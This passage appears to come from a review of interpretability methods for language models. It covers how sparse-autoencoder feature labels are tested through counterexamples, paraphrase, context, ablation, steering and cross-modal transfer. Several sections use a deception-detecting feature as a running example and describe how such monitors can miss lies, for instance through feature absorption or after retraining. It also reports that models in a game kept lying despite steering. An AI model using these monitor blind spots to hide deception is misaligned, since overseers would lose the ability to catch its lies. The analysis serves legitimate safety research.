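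Labels can also be too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" after "don't". The label "the word 'stop'" fits every passage that activates the feature but wrongly predicts a response to every other "stop". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, report that automatic labels are often too broad and omit a feature's other meanings. They propose testing labels on sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. The pictures of Catwoman without Halle Berry served the same purpose in testing the Halle Berry neuron.

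Some researchers now show the labelling model more than the passages that activate a feature most strongly. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) sorted documents into bands by how strongly they activated a feature, with a separate band for inactive documents. A language model wrote each label from 10 documents spread across the bands, then used only that label to guess the bands of 50 documents. This should catch a feature that responds to different things at different strengths, as CLIP's East Africa unit did. But few of the inactive documents will involve closely related concepts, or be examples of the concept that the feature missed, unless someone chooses them for their resemblance to the concept.

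An autoencoder can score well without being fully trained. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compared trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values, which scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained ones. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) consider labels based on observed behaviour superficial. In *SAEVerbalizer*, they trained a language model to describe a feature from its direction alone, though such a label would still need testing on new inputs.

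### One neuron, several apparent concepts

The problem is older than sparse autoencoders. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran BERT on four collections of sentences and read the ten sentences in each collection that most activated each neuron. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". Those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

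A neuron would have seemed easy to label from any one of the four collections of sentences. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, and both found a pattern in 80 percent of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 percent of random sets. But the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activity seemed as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 82 percent of their sets.

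Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation is that BERT responds to similar sentences with similar activity, so sentences on one subject form a cluster. The top ten sentences for a direction come from whichever cluster lies furthest along it, even if the direction has no meaning of its own. Each collection of sentences occupies a different region of BERT's activity, so a different cluster lies furthest along the same direction.

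A sparse autoencoder reduces this problem because its features are inactive on most inputs. Every collection has ten sentences that activate a BERT neuron most strongly, even if its response to them is weak, but a feature for songs can be inactive throughout a collection that never mentions songs. Researchers can still be misled if they take all their passages from one source, so Bolukbasi and colleagues' advice to test on several collections applies to these features too.

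### Inserting trigger words into unrelated text

The most thorough test of an abstract label concerns reasoning. Several research groups had looked for reasoning features by comparing a model's activity on chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before an answer, with its activity on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether features found in this way deserve the name. They set three requirements for a genuine reasoning feature:

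- It responds reliably to text that involves reasoning, and much less to other text.
- It does not respond to other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- Its response stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

In the terms used for human neurons, the first two requirements concern selectivity and the last is close to strict invariance.

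The researchers studied six models in 22 configurations, each a combination of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning text. The two collections were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and reasoned answers to general questions. The comparison text came from a large general collection. For each feature, they calculated Cohen's d, the difference between its average responses to the reasoning text and the comparison text, divided by the typical spread of those responses. They took the 100 features with the highest d in each configuration as candidates.

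They then found the words and short phrases that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them into passages from the comparison text. In one version, they added three words to a passage of 64 tokens. If the feature represents reasoning, this should make little difference, because a few scattered words do not turn a news report into an argument. Ma and colleagues tried several ways of inserting the words and classified each feature by the largest effect. Adding up their results for the three main models gives 1,400 candidates, though some features may appear twice because both reasoning collections selected them:

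| Largest effect of the inserted words | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of 0.8 or more) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

Depending on the configuration, 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features showed at least a small effect. This is strong evidence that many of them respond to words typical of reasoning. It doesn't show that they respond only to those words, because d compares the change in a feature's response with the spread of responses, not with the feature's response to real reasoning. A feature that reliably rises from 0 to 1 when those words are inserted has a large d, even if a real proof would raise it to 20.

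### Searching for counterexamples

Features that ignored the inserted words might still respond to a longer pattern, such as the way textbooks introduce a problem. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these features from each of the main configurations, 248 in all, and asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro to refute their label. Gemini read the passages that activated the feature most and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

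- False positives, which contain no reasoning but fit the proposed pattern. One counted if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the original reasoning passages.
- False negatives, which reword a strongly activating passage and keep its reasoning. One counted if the feature's activation fell below 5 percent of that maximum.

Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop once it had three of each. It then classified the feature using all the evidence. None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something else. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" and "I need to figure out", or to formal phrases such as "We are given" and "The problem asks".

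The result is good evidence against strict invariance, because a response that falls below 5 percent of its maximum has almost disappeared. But it doesn't show how often the features fail. If Gemini tried 100 paraphrases, a feature that missed only 5 percent of them would be expected to produce five false negatives, more than the search required. No one has run such a search on a human neuron. The main experiments also did not test a feature with an undisputed label in the same way, so it is unclear whether any feature could pass.

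The researchers' method of choosing candidates may also have made a reasoning feature harder to find. Mathematical solutions differ most obviously from general text in their style, so features for style should rank highest. General text also contains arguments, so a true reasoning feature would respond to some of it and might not reach the top 100. The models were also given reasoning that someone else had written, so the test would miss a feature that is active only while a model works out its own answer. Similarly, a feature for talk about deception differs from a feature for the act of deceiving.

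Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why autoencoders might favour such phrases. They treat the activity on a reasoning text as the sum of a cue, such as the word "wait", which always has the same direction, and everything else, which varies from text to text. Suppose both parts have a size of 1, but the second is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 in each. If the autoencoder has one feature for each direction, the best solution sets entries smaller than λ/2 to zero and subtracts λ/2 from the rest, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. With λ = 0.5, the cue's entry falls from 1 to 0.75 and the other 100 entries become zero.

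This result depends on the assumption that the cue is the only thing reasoning texts have in common. If they also shared a direction for reasoning, the autoencoder could keep that direction just as easily. The calculation explains how the autoencoder could favor a cue over reasoning, but it isn't evidence that there is no reasoning direction. Ma and colleagues accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, or that one feature may respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning.

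They see a similar risk for other abstract labels. For example, features that predict when a model will refuse a request also correlate with particular refusal phrases. A researcher could easily apply the insertion test to deception features by adding "lied", "pretended" and "secretly" to weather reports and checking whether the features respond.

### Whether features survive rewording

A counterexample search looks for the worst cases, so a separate test is needed to measure how often a feature fails to respond to ordinary rewording. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the chance that it responds to text similar to the passages that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 such passages without the feature's label and asked for ten similar texts. Omitting the label matters because a feature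 labelled "deception" that doesn't respond to new texts about deception may just have the wrong label.

Among 1,347 features with high interpretability scores in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, most responded to more than half of their new texts. But 82 (6 percent) responded to half or fewer, including 23 (2 percent) that responded to a fifth or fewer. Poorly written texts did not explain these failures. People judged 79 percent of the failed texts indistinguishable from a feature's real passages, compared with 83 percent for other real passages.

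These figures probably overstate how well the autoencoder's features perform overall. Tian and colleagues started with 10,000 features and excluded almost 80 percent, because they were too rare or did not respond to shortened versions of the passages that had activated them. The new texts also stay close to the old ones. If every passage that activates a "deception" feature concerns insurance fraud, the new texts will too, and the feature can score 100 percent without being tested on any other kind of deception.

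Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether features stay active when a text is paraphrased. They studied autoencoders for GPT-2 that keep only the k strongest features for each token. In the largest autoencoders, features active on at least half of all inputs stayed active after a paraphrase 96 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for features active on 0.5 to 5 percent of inputs. The 96 percent rate is limited evidence of invariance, because a feature active on 96 percent of all inputs would reach it even if the paraphrase were replaced with unrelated text. The 59 percent rate for the rarer features is far above what chance would produce.

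The cutoff explains many of the losses. Features closest to it dropped out 94 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those furthest above it. A feature just above the cutoff can drop out because another feature has become slightly stronger, even though the model's own activity has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues raised the survival of rare features by 9 percentage points with training that keeps a feature ranked above its competitors when the text is reworded. A feature that passes after such training provides less evidence about the original model, as is also true of training that rewards shared features for pictures and captions.

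The two studies reach different conclusions about what makes features fragile. Tian and colleagues found that autoencoders with more features did worse, and that raising k, the number of features that can be active at once, helped. Huang and colleagues found that the number of features had almost no effect, and that raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the share of rare features that survived from 65 to 50 percent. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features they kept, in autoencoders with up to a million features, whereas Huang and colleagues' autoencoders for GPT-2 had at most about 12,000. An engineer therefore cannot choose a reliable autoencoder from its size and k alone, and has to test the features.

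Some researchers already assume that rewording a text doesn't change its features. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) judges whether a paraphrase has kept a text's meaning by comparing the autoencoder features of the two versions. If a faithful paraphrase doesn't activate a rare feature that the original did, this measure wrongly counts the difference as a change of meaning.

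### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting can make a concept look less stable than it is in the model. It occurs when a larger sparse autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. For example, a small autoencoder might have one deception feature, while a larger one has separate features for fraud, white lies and bluffing at cards. Each narrow feature misses most deceptions, although together they may cover them all.

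In feature absorption, the general feature remains but has gaps. Tian and colleagues describe a "math" feature that fails to respond when a more specific "algebra" feature does. The sparsity penalty rewards this. Suppose that text about algebra produces activity of 1 along a direction for mathematics and 1 along a perpendicular direction for what is particular to algebra. Two separate features would each need an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single algebra feature that points halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours it:

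| Text | Model's activity along the mathematics direction | "Math" feature | "Algebra" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Geometry | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Algebra | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

A researcher might reword the problem "Double a number and add three, and you get eleven. What is the number?" as "Solve 2x + 3 = 11". The "math" feature might respond to the first version but not to the second, where the "algebra" feature responds instead. A researcher who tracked only the "math" feature would record a failure of invariance, even though the model's activity along the mathematics direction is 1 in both cases.

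When a feature misses a paraphrase, researchers can check whether the autoencoder caused the miss. They can measure the model's activity along the feature's direction before the autoencoder applies its cutoff or penalty, and look for a feature with a similar direction that became active instead. If the activity is still there, the miss comes from the autoencoder. Otherwise, the model itself responds differently to the two wordings along that direction.

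This distinction matters for a claim about the model, but it doesn't make a monitor reliable. If an "insurance fraud" feature absorbs part of a "deception" feature, an alarm connected to the "deception" feature won't go off during insurance fraud. Someone checking the label wouldn't notice the gap, because the passages that activate the feature most strongly are all good examples of other deceptions.

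### Context that should and should not change the response

Rewording changes the expression but keeps the content. A change of context can preserve the concept being tested or remove it. A deception can remain a deception when the topic, style or speaker changes, so a deception feature should stay active across those changes. Negation, irony, quotation and fiction can turn almost the same words into something that is not a deception, and the feature's activation should then fall.

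The matched sentences below test the claim that a feature responds when a text presents a deception as having really happened:

| What changes | Sentence | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The seller knew the engine was cracked and told the buyer it was sound. | Active |
| Topic | The student knew she had failed the exam and told her parents she had passed. | Active |
| Style | He knew that engine was bust and swore blind to her it was fine. | Active |
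| Speaker | I knew the engine was cracked and told the buyer it was sound. | Active |
| Irrelevant detail | It was a wet Tuesday, and the seller knew the engine was cracked and told the buyer it was sound. | Active |
| The seller's belief | The seller thought the cracked engine was sound and told the buyer it was sound. | Inactive |
| Negation | The seller knew the engine was cracked and never pretended to the buyer that it was sound. | Inactive |
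| Irony | The seller pointed at the crack in the engine, laughed and told the buyer it was sound. | Inactive |
| Quotation | The grammar book's example was "The seller knew the engine was cracked and told the buyer it was sound." | Inactive |
| Fiction | In the novel, the seller knew the engine was cracked and told the buyer it was sound. | Inactive |

Features for other concepts would respond to different sentences. A feature for false statements would also respond to the mistaken seller and probably to the joking one. A feature for car sales would respond to every sentence except the one about the exam. A feature for the word "pretended" would respond only to the negated sentence, where there is no deception. A feature could match the expected pattern on ten sentences by accident, so a researcher would need dozens of sets of sentences on different subjects.

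The expected responses depend on what researchers claim the feature represents. A feature that represents the idea of deception, real or imagined, should respond to the novel and perhaps to the grammar book too. A feature that represents the model's own attempt to deceive, as the monitor requires, should stay inactive for all ten sentences, because the model is only reading. Researchers have to choose the claim before they see the results, or they can explain away almost any response.

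Word order also affects these tests. Most language models process text from left to right, so their activity at one word cannot depend on later words. If a sentence ends with "at least in the novel", that phrase cannot change the feature's activation at earlier words. Ma and colleagues scored each passage by a feature's highest activation at any token, so an early response would count as an error even if the feature stopped responding after that phrase. A fairer test puts the context first, as the sentence about the novel does, or compares activations at the final full stop.

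Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how irrelevant context affects features. They changed each of 1,000 prompts in six ways. Four changes added irrelevant context or put the prompt inside a different format, and two made small edits to its wording or punctuation. They then measured features at the part of the prompt that stayed the same. In all 27 autoencoders, from eight models, the added context and formats changed the features more than the small edits did. Judging by their averages, the change was about three times as large.

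This comparison covers only the features that changed most consistently, so it doesn't show what share of all features depend on context. Some of the changes may also be correct, since a feature for text inside a form ought to respond to a prompt placed inside a form. But the changes can also cause errors. Mei and Ma trained simple classifiers to recognize harmful requests from the features of two models, then applied the same kinds of change to new requests. The classifiers misjudged some requests that they had judged correctly before, although what the requests asked for was the same.

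### The case for a narrower label

A feature that fails as a reasoning feature may still detect something else well. One that responds to "We are given" and "The problem asks" could be an excellent detector of how textbooks state problems. On this defence, Ma and colleagues refuted only the label "reasoning", which researchers should replace with a narrower description.

Narrow features can be useful. Dugan and colleagues built a detector of AI-written text from features with high-scoring labels, many of which describe habits of wording. On one collection of text unlike its training data, the detector scored 92 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms, while a conventional network trained for the same task scored 75. On text like the training data, the conventional network scored higher, 98 to 91. A feature used for this purpose should change with the wording,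 because one that stayed the same under every paraphrase would be a worse clue to who wrote the text.

The defence is untestable if researchers can narrow a label after every failure. Zhang and colleagues define a concept as any set of inputs. Under that definition, every unit represents some concept, and no test could show otherwise. A narrower label is informative only if it predicts responses to inputs that weren't used to choose it. For example, the label "phrases that introduce a textbook problem" predicts that the feature will respond to "Consider the following" but not to a proof written as a dialogue, and either prediction could be wrong.

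Narrowing a feature's label also narrows what the feature can be used for. Suppose further tests show that a "deception" feature responds reliably to admissions of lying in English and to nothing else. A researcher could use it to find confessions in a large collection of transcripts. But it would not respond when a model tells a customer that a faulty product has passed its tests, because the model is not admitting to a lie. Detecting that lie would require other features, or a classifier that uses many features at once.

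## Changing a unit and watching what the model does

Most of the tests described so far measure how a unit responds to an input. A feature could be active whenever a text presents a deception, in every wording and language, and still have no effect on what the model does if no later layer responds to it. The feature would reliably indicate deception, but it could not explain why the model calls a seller dishonest.

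### Information, use and error

For this reason, many philosophers hold that a unit represents a concept only if the rest of the system uses it that way. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into three conditions for language models:

- Information: the model's activity carries information about a property, so a classifier can learn to read the property from it.
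- Use: the model relies on that information to do its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activity can be wrong about the property, and such errors explain some of the model's mistakes.

To test use, researchers change the activity so that it carries less information about the property, then check whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows exactly how later layers read the activity, so Harding uses classifiers as stand-ins for them. Let h be the activity, a(h) the activity after the change, and g a classifier that predicts whether a word is a noun or a verb. The change has removed information if the classifier's uncertainty, measured by the entropy H, rises:

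H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

If the classifier gave "noun" a probability of 90 percent before the change and 50 percent after it, the entropy H rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two options. H should rise in the same way for every accurate classifier that could plausibly resemble the later layers. Classifiers for all other properties should give almost the same answers as before.

Requiring that the change leave other properties intact prevents false positives. For example, a model completing "The man with the children … at us" may prefer "waves" to "wave". If that preference disappears when researchers remove information about which nouns are singular, the model may have used that information. However, the change may also have scrambled information about which noun is the subject, which alone could explain the result.

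To test for misrepresentation, researchers instead correct the activity and check whether the model's error goes away. A model that rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical may have taken "waltzes" for a verb. If researchers change the activity so that the classifiers label the word a noun, and the model then accepts the sentence, the original activity misrepresented the word. For a deception feature, they could find an honest mistake that the model wrongly calls a lie, turn the feature down and check whether the model stops calling it a lie.

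No experiment can check every classifier and every other property. Harding therefore treats representation as a matter of degree, with a threshold that depends on what researchers want to explain.

### When detection is enough

Other philosophers set weaker conditions for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that bases representation on carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. On that view, a classifier that can read a property from a model's activity is already good evidence that the model represents the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops only the condition about misrepresentation, on the grounds that representing or misrepresenting something does not by itself explain success or failure. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) still requires that the model use the representation, but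 warns that this is hard to check while the model's overall algorithm is unknown.

The case for relying on detection alone is strongest for monitoring. If a feature is active whenever a model lies and at no other time, a company can connect an alarm to it without knowing whether the model uses the feature. The company can also count a missed lie as an error, because the alarm was designed to catch lies.

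Whether later layers use the feature matters again when the model changes. If they need the feature to produce a lie, further training can't easily separate the two. If they don't use it, training could break the link between the feature and lying without changing the model's outputs, and the monitor would stop working unnoticed. A company that relies on detection alone should therefore retest its monitor after every update. To claim that the model lied because the feature was active, the company needs evidence that later layers use the feature.

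### How ablation and steering work

Researchers ablate a sparse autoencoder's feature in four steps:

1. They run the model on a prompt as far as the autoencoder's layer and record the activity there.
2. The autoencoder's encoder computes the feature's activation.
3. They multiply the feature's direction by this activation and subtract the result from the activity.
4. They let the remaining layers run and compare the output with the original.

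To steer a model, researchers add a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activity. In an invented two-dimensional example, the activity is (7, 5), and a feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has an activation of 5. Ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) and leaves (4, 1). Steering with a strength of 10 adds (6, 8) to the original activity and gives (13, 13). Researchers can also swap in the activation the feature had on another input, which keeps its value within the range the model produces on its own.

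Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature for a task, and steering tests whether adding more of it changes the output. Either test can show no effect even when the model uses the feature. For example, ablating a "deception" feature may change nothing because a similar feature carries the same information. This is likely when an autoencoder has split one concept into several features.

### Neuron labels tested by observation and by intervention

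Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the same set of labels in both ways. The labels came from a project that used GPT-4 to describe about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. The researchers sampled 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8 in that project's own evaluation.

In the observational test, the neurons were active on only 64 percent of the examples that matched their labels. For instance, a neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. When a neuron was active, its label matched the text 50 percent of the time.

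The intervention test used tasks that depend on the labelled concept. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. The researchers can replace a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

Huang and colleagues grouped neurons with similar labels, such as numbers or locations, and swapped increasing shares of them. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did no better than randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by how closely their measured activity followed the relevant words did much better. In the first layer, the top 20 percent of these, still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The researchers found no task where changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

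These results are strong evidence against claims such as "this neuron represents years", though the model may represent years across many neurons. They also suggest that the labels were part of the problem, because careful measurements of what activates a neuron helped find neurons that affect the model's behavior.

### Features that detect and features that steer

Steering first attracted wide attention in 2024, when Anthropic's researchers held the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its usual maximum activation and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The feature also activated on mentions of the bridge, so its label matched its effect on the output, but this may not be true of other features.

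Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that when a feature activates on a concept, steering with that feature usually doesn't make the model produce the concept. They sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and listed the 20 output tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its output score measures how much steering with the feature raises the probability of a listed token after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

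Most features had an input score or an output score near zero. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones. A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Moderate steering with it had no recognizable effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

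Choosing features by their output scores improved steering. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold gain over an earlier benchmark's results, but their features already did better than the benchmark's before this selection. Selection raised their average score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found that the features whose activity correlates best with a behaviour are not the best for steering it.

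However, both of Arad and colleagues' scores concern words. The "hair" feature may be active just before the word, after a phrase such as "her long, dark". It would then detect that hair is about to come up, even though its input score is 0. Features in the middle layers had low scores of both kinds, yet other researchers found the most features shared between languages in these layers. A low input score is therefore weak evidence that a feature fails to detect an abstract concept.

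Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, examine a feature's role using the model's weights, without collecting activations. They multiply the feature's directions by those weights to calculate which input tokens would activate it, which output tokens it promotes, and how it affects attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text. About a quarter of the features in the two Gemma-2 models promoted a coherent set of output tokens.

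They checked these predictions by ablation. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing such a feature changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing another feature of equal size at the same position changed it by only 0.02 to 0.13. The weights linked some other features to a particular attention pattern, a role that a label such as "cold things" cannot describe. Removing these features disrupted that pattern far more than removing comparable features did.

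The figure of one quarter depends partly on the thresholds Liu and Deng chose. One of their three criteria requires a feature's favoured tokens to have similar spellings, such as "trust", "trusted" and "distrust", so a deception feature that favoured "lie", "fraud" and "pretend" could fail it. The method is therefore better at finding features for words than for abstract concepts.

The company with the deception monitor could use a feature that responds to lies to flag possible lies, but turning that feature down might not make the model honest. When DeLeeuw and colleagues steered more than 100 deception-related features in their party game, the models still lied.

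### Why a strong steering effect can mislead

A large enough change to a unit can take the model's activity far outside its normal range, so the output is weak evidence of how the model works on ordinary text. At high strength, the "hair" feature made the model output only the word "hair", over and over. Even the successful multilingual swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku needed activations well above normal. Researchers should therefore report the lowest strength that works and compare it with naturally occurring activations.

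Steering can also produce the right words without the concept. A model chooses its next word by giving each word w a score, roughly the product h · u, where h is the activity in the last layer and u is the output direction for that word. Adding a vector v with strength α changes the score to

h · u + α(v · u)

Adding a vector to a model's last layer makes a word more likely if the vector points partly along that word's output direction. A researcher could therefore make a model keep writing "bridge" by adding the output direction for "bridge", even though this direction might play no part in how the model represents bridges.

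Better tests measure something other than whether the model uses words associated with the concept. If a feature represents deception, steering it while the model reads about a car sale should change whether the model says the buyer deserves a refund, but not what it says about the car's colour. Steering with a random vector of the same size should change neither answer.

### Carrying a change from text to pictures

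Intervention also allows a stricter test of invariance. If a direction found in one language or medium represents the concept, changing it should have the matching effect in others. The multilingual swaps passed this test for groups of features, and several studies have since applied it to text and pictures.

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took a "red" feature from an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B, a text-only model. They added the feature's direction at the image positions in PaliGemma2-10B, which Google built from Gemma-2-9B, while it processed a yellow-orange image. As they increased the strength, the model's most likely answer changed from "yellow-orange" to "orange", then to "red". The intermediate answer is informative because just making the model more likely to say "red" would not obviously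 produce "orange" first.

They also used directions averaged from text to improve the models' answers about where objects are in a picture. This is weaker evidence of a shared concept, because the largest gain, 7.3 percentage points in PaliGemma2-3B, came from applying the directions at the text positions. The gain was only 2.7 points when they applied them at the picture positions.

The best-controlled evidence concerns emotions. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) derived directions for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures. They added each direction to the activations of three models as the models processed new photographs of faces. In Qwen3-VL, a direction from photographs raised the log-probability of its own emotion by 4.96, multiplying its probability by about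 140, and lowered the log-probabilities of the other emotions. Random directions of the same size had almost no effect. Directions from stories worked about as well as those from pictures, although the cosine similarity between the two sets was only 0.15 to 0.31.

Two further results make it unlikely that the directions merely promote emotion words. Steering changed Qwen3-VL's answer about the emotion for 47 percent of the photographs but its answer about gender for only 2 percent. Steering towards anger or fear also moved the model's judgement of a face towards dangerous, and steering towards happiness moved it towards safe. Xing and colleagues found that removing the emotion directions impaired the models' recognition of emotions much more than removing random directions did. These results come close to meeting Harding's test of use, though gender is only one of the many other properties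 that should have stayed the same.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, tested transfer both ways in three models that generate text and pictures with the same weights. For each of eight concepts, they averaged the difference in activity between 100 matched pairs, such as a happy and a sad version of one picture. They then measured "recovery", the effect of a direction from the other form divided by the effect of one from the same form. In UniAR, the model with the strongest transfer, recovery in the middle layers averaged 84 percent for pictures and 74 percent for text. The table gives averages over all three models and several layers for five of the concepts:

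| Concept | Text direction applied to pictures | Picture direction applied to text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Age | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

In two of the models, the picture directions steered pictures poorly, which makes the ratio large, so values above 1 do not mean that text directions are unusually good. Recovery also compares each direction over its own range of usable strengths, and directions from the other form needed larger strengths. The angle between the directions may explain part of that difference. In UniAR's middle layers, the happy–sad directions from text and pictures had a cosine similarity of 0.47, so a text direction needs about 1/0.47, or 2.1, times the strength to move the activity equally far along the picture direction. In the terms of the earlier tests, the effect is tolerant to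 form but not strictly invariant.

A direction that steers the model on both pictures and sentences may still not work as a single detector for both. In the same layers, the average representation of happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Adding the same direction can shift both pictures and sentences toward happy, but a detection threshold set on sentences might be wrong for every picture.

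Testing transfer between text and images can also show that a label is too narrow. Zeng and colleagues found a direction that switches UniAR's writing from English to French. When they applied it to pictures, it produced mansard roofs and Art Nouveau posters and made people look more feminine. The direction seems to cover things associated with France, much as CLIP's Trump unit covers things associated with Trump. A test on text alone would have supported the label "French language".

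Changes to facts carry over less well. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, altered models' weights to make the models complete a sentence with a new fact, such as that apples are blue. They then asked for a picture without mentioning the new fact. The best combination of model and editing method produced the right picture only 18.5 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent success in text. The text test was easier because it required only the first token of the new answer. More of the pictures were correct when the models first generated text stating facts about the subject.

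This need not contradict the steering results. Gao and colleagues changed stored facts, in models with different designs, whereas Zeng and colleagues changed the activity at the picture positions directly. A model could use the same direction for blue in text and pictures but fail to retrieve the edited fact about apples when it draws one. The steering experiments are more relevant to claims about a concept, while Gao and colleagues' result casts doubt on claims that the edited model has learned that apples are blue.

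### Why human neurons lack this evidence

No one has switched a single human concept cell on or off and tested whether the patient still recognizes the person. The microwires in the recording studies only record activity. Current from a clinical electrode affects large numbers of neurons at once, and the methods for controlling chosen neurons with light in mice require genetically modifying the cells. The recordings therefore show only correlations, and the causal evidence is better for some directions in AI models than for any concept cell.

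Even if researchers could switch off a single human neuron perfectly, they might learn little, because Waydo and colleagues estimate that millions of neurons respond to a typical object. Silencing one would probably change nothing a patient could report. In a model, a direction combines the activity of many artificial neurons, and researchers can remove all of it at once. The closest human equivalent would be to silence the whole cell assembly for Jennifer Aniston while leaving those for her associates intact, but nobody knows which neurons belong to it.

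Recognition may also be the wrong task to test. People who have lost both hippocampi can usually still recognize people they knew long before, but they have great difficulty forming new memories of events. If concept cells serve memory, as many researchers who study them believe, a patient with a silenced Aniston assembly might still be able to name Aniston in a photograph but not remember an hour later having seen it.

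## A graded set of requirements, with a worked example

Researchers say that a unit "represents" a concept based on very different results, such as a neuron responding to several photographs of one actress, a feature being active on both a sentence and its translation, or a direction changing how a model judges a face. A graded set of requirements would match each claim to the tests that could refute it.

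### Earlier proposals

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that researchers rely too much on intuition when they interpret neural networks, for example when they measure what single neurons seem to mean. They grade hypotheses from very weak to strong, and a strong one specifies the result that would refute it. "This feature has something to do with deception" is weak, because almost any response would fit it. "This feature responds to at least half of all English descriptions of deception and to at most a fifth of honest mistakes" is stronger, because missing either threshold would refute it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that research on causes and mechanisms comes closer to this standard than other work, though its hypotheses are still weakly to moderately falsifiable.

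Herrmann and Levinstein, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal state that works like a belief:

- Accuracy: the state is usually right about questions the model should be able to answer.
- Coherence: it respects logic and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence.
- Uniformity: one method of reading it works for every subject. If a direction means "true" for sentences about cities and "false" for sentences about plants, the method has to change with the subject, and the requirement fails.
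- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output.

A state can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and none is enough alone. An earlier project trained classifiers to tell from a model's activity whether a sentence was true, and they were right more than 80 percent of the time on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent, because the classifiers had learned something that coincided with truth only in the original sentences. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) later applied all four requirements in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* and found that large models did well on accuracy and use but only moderately on coherence.

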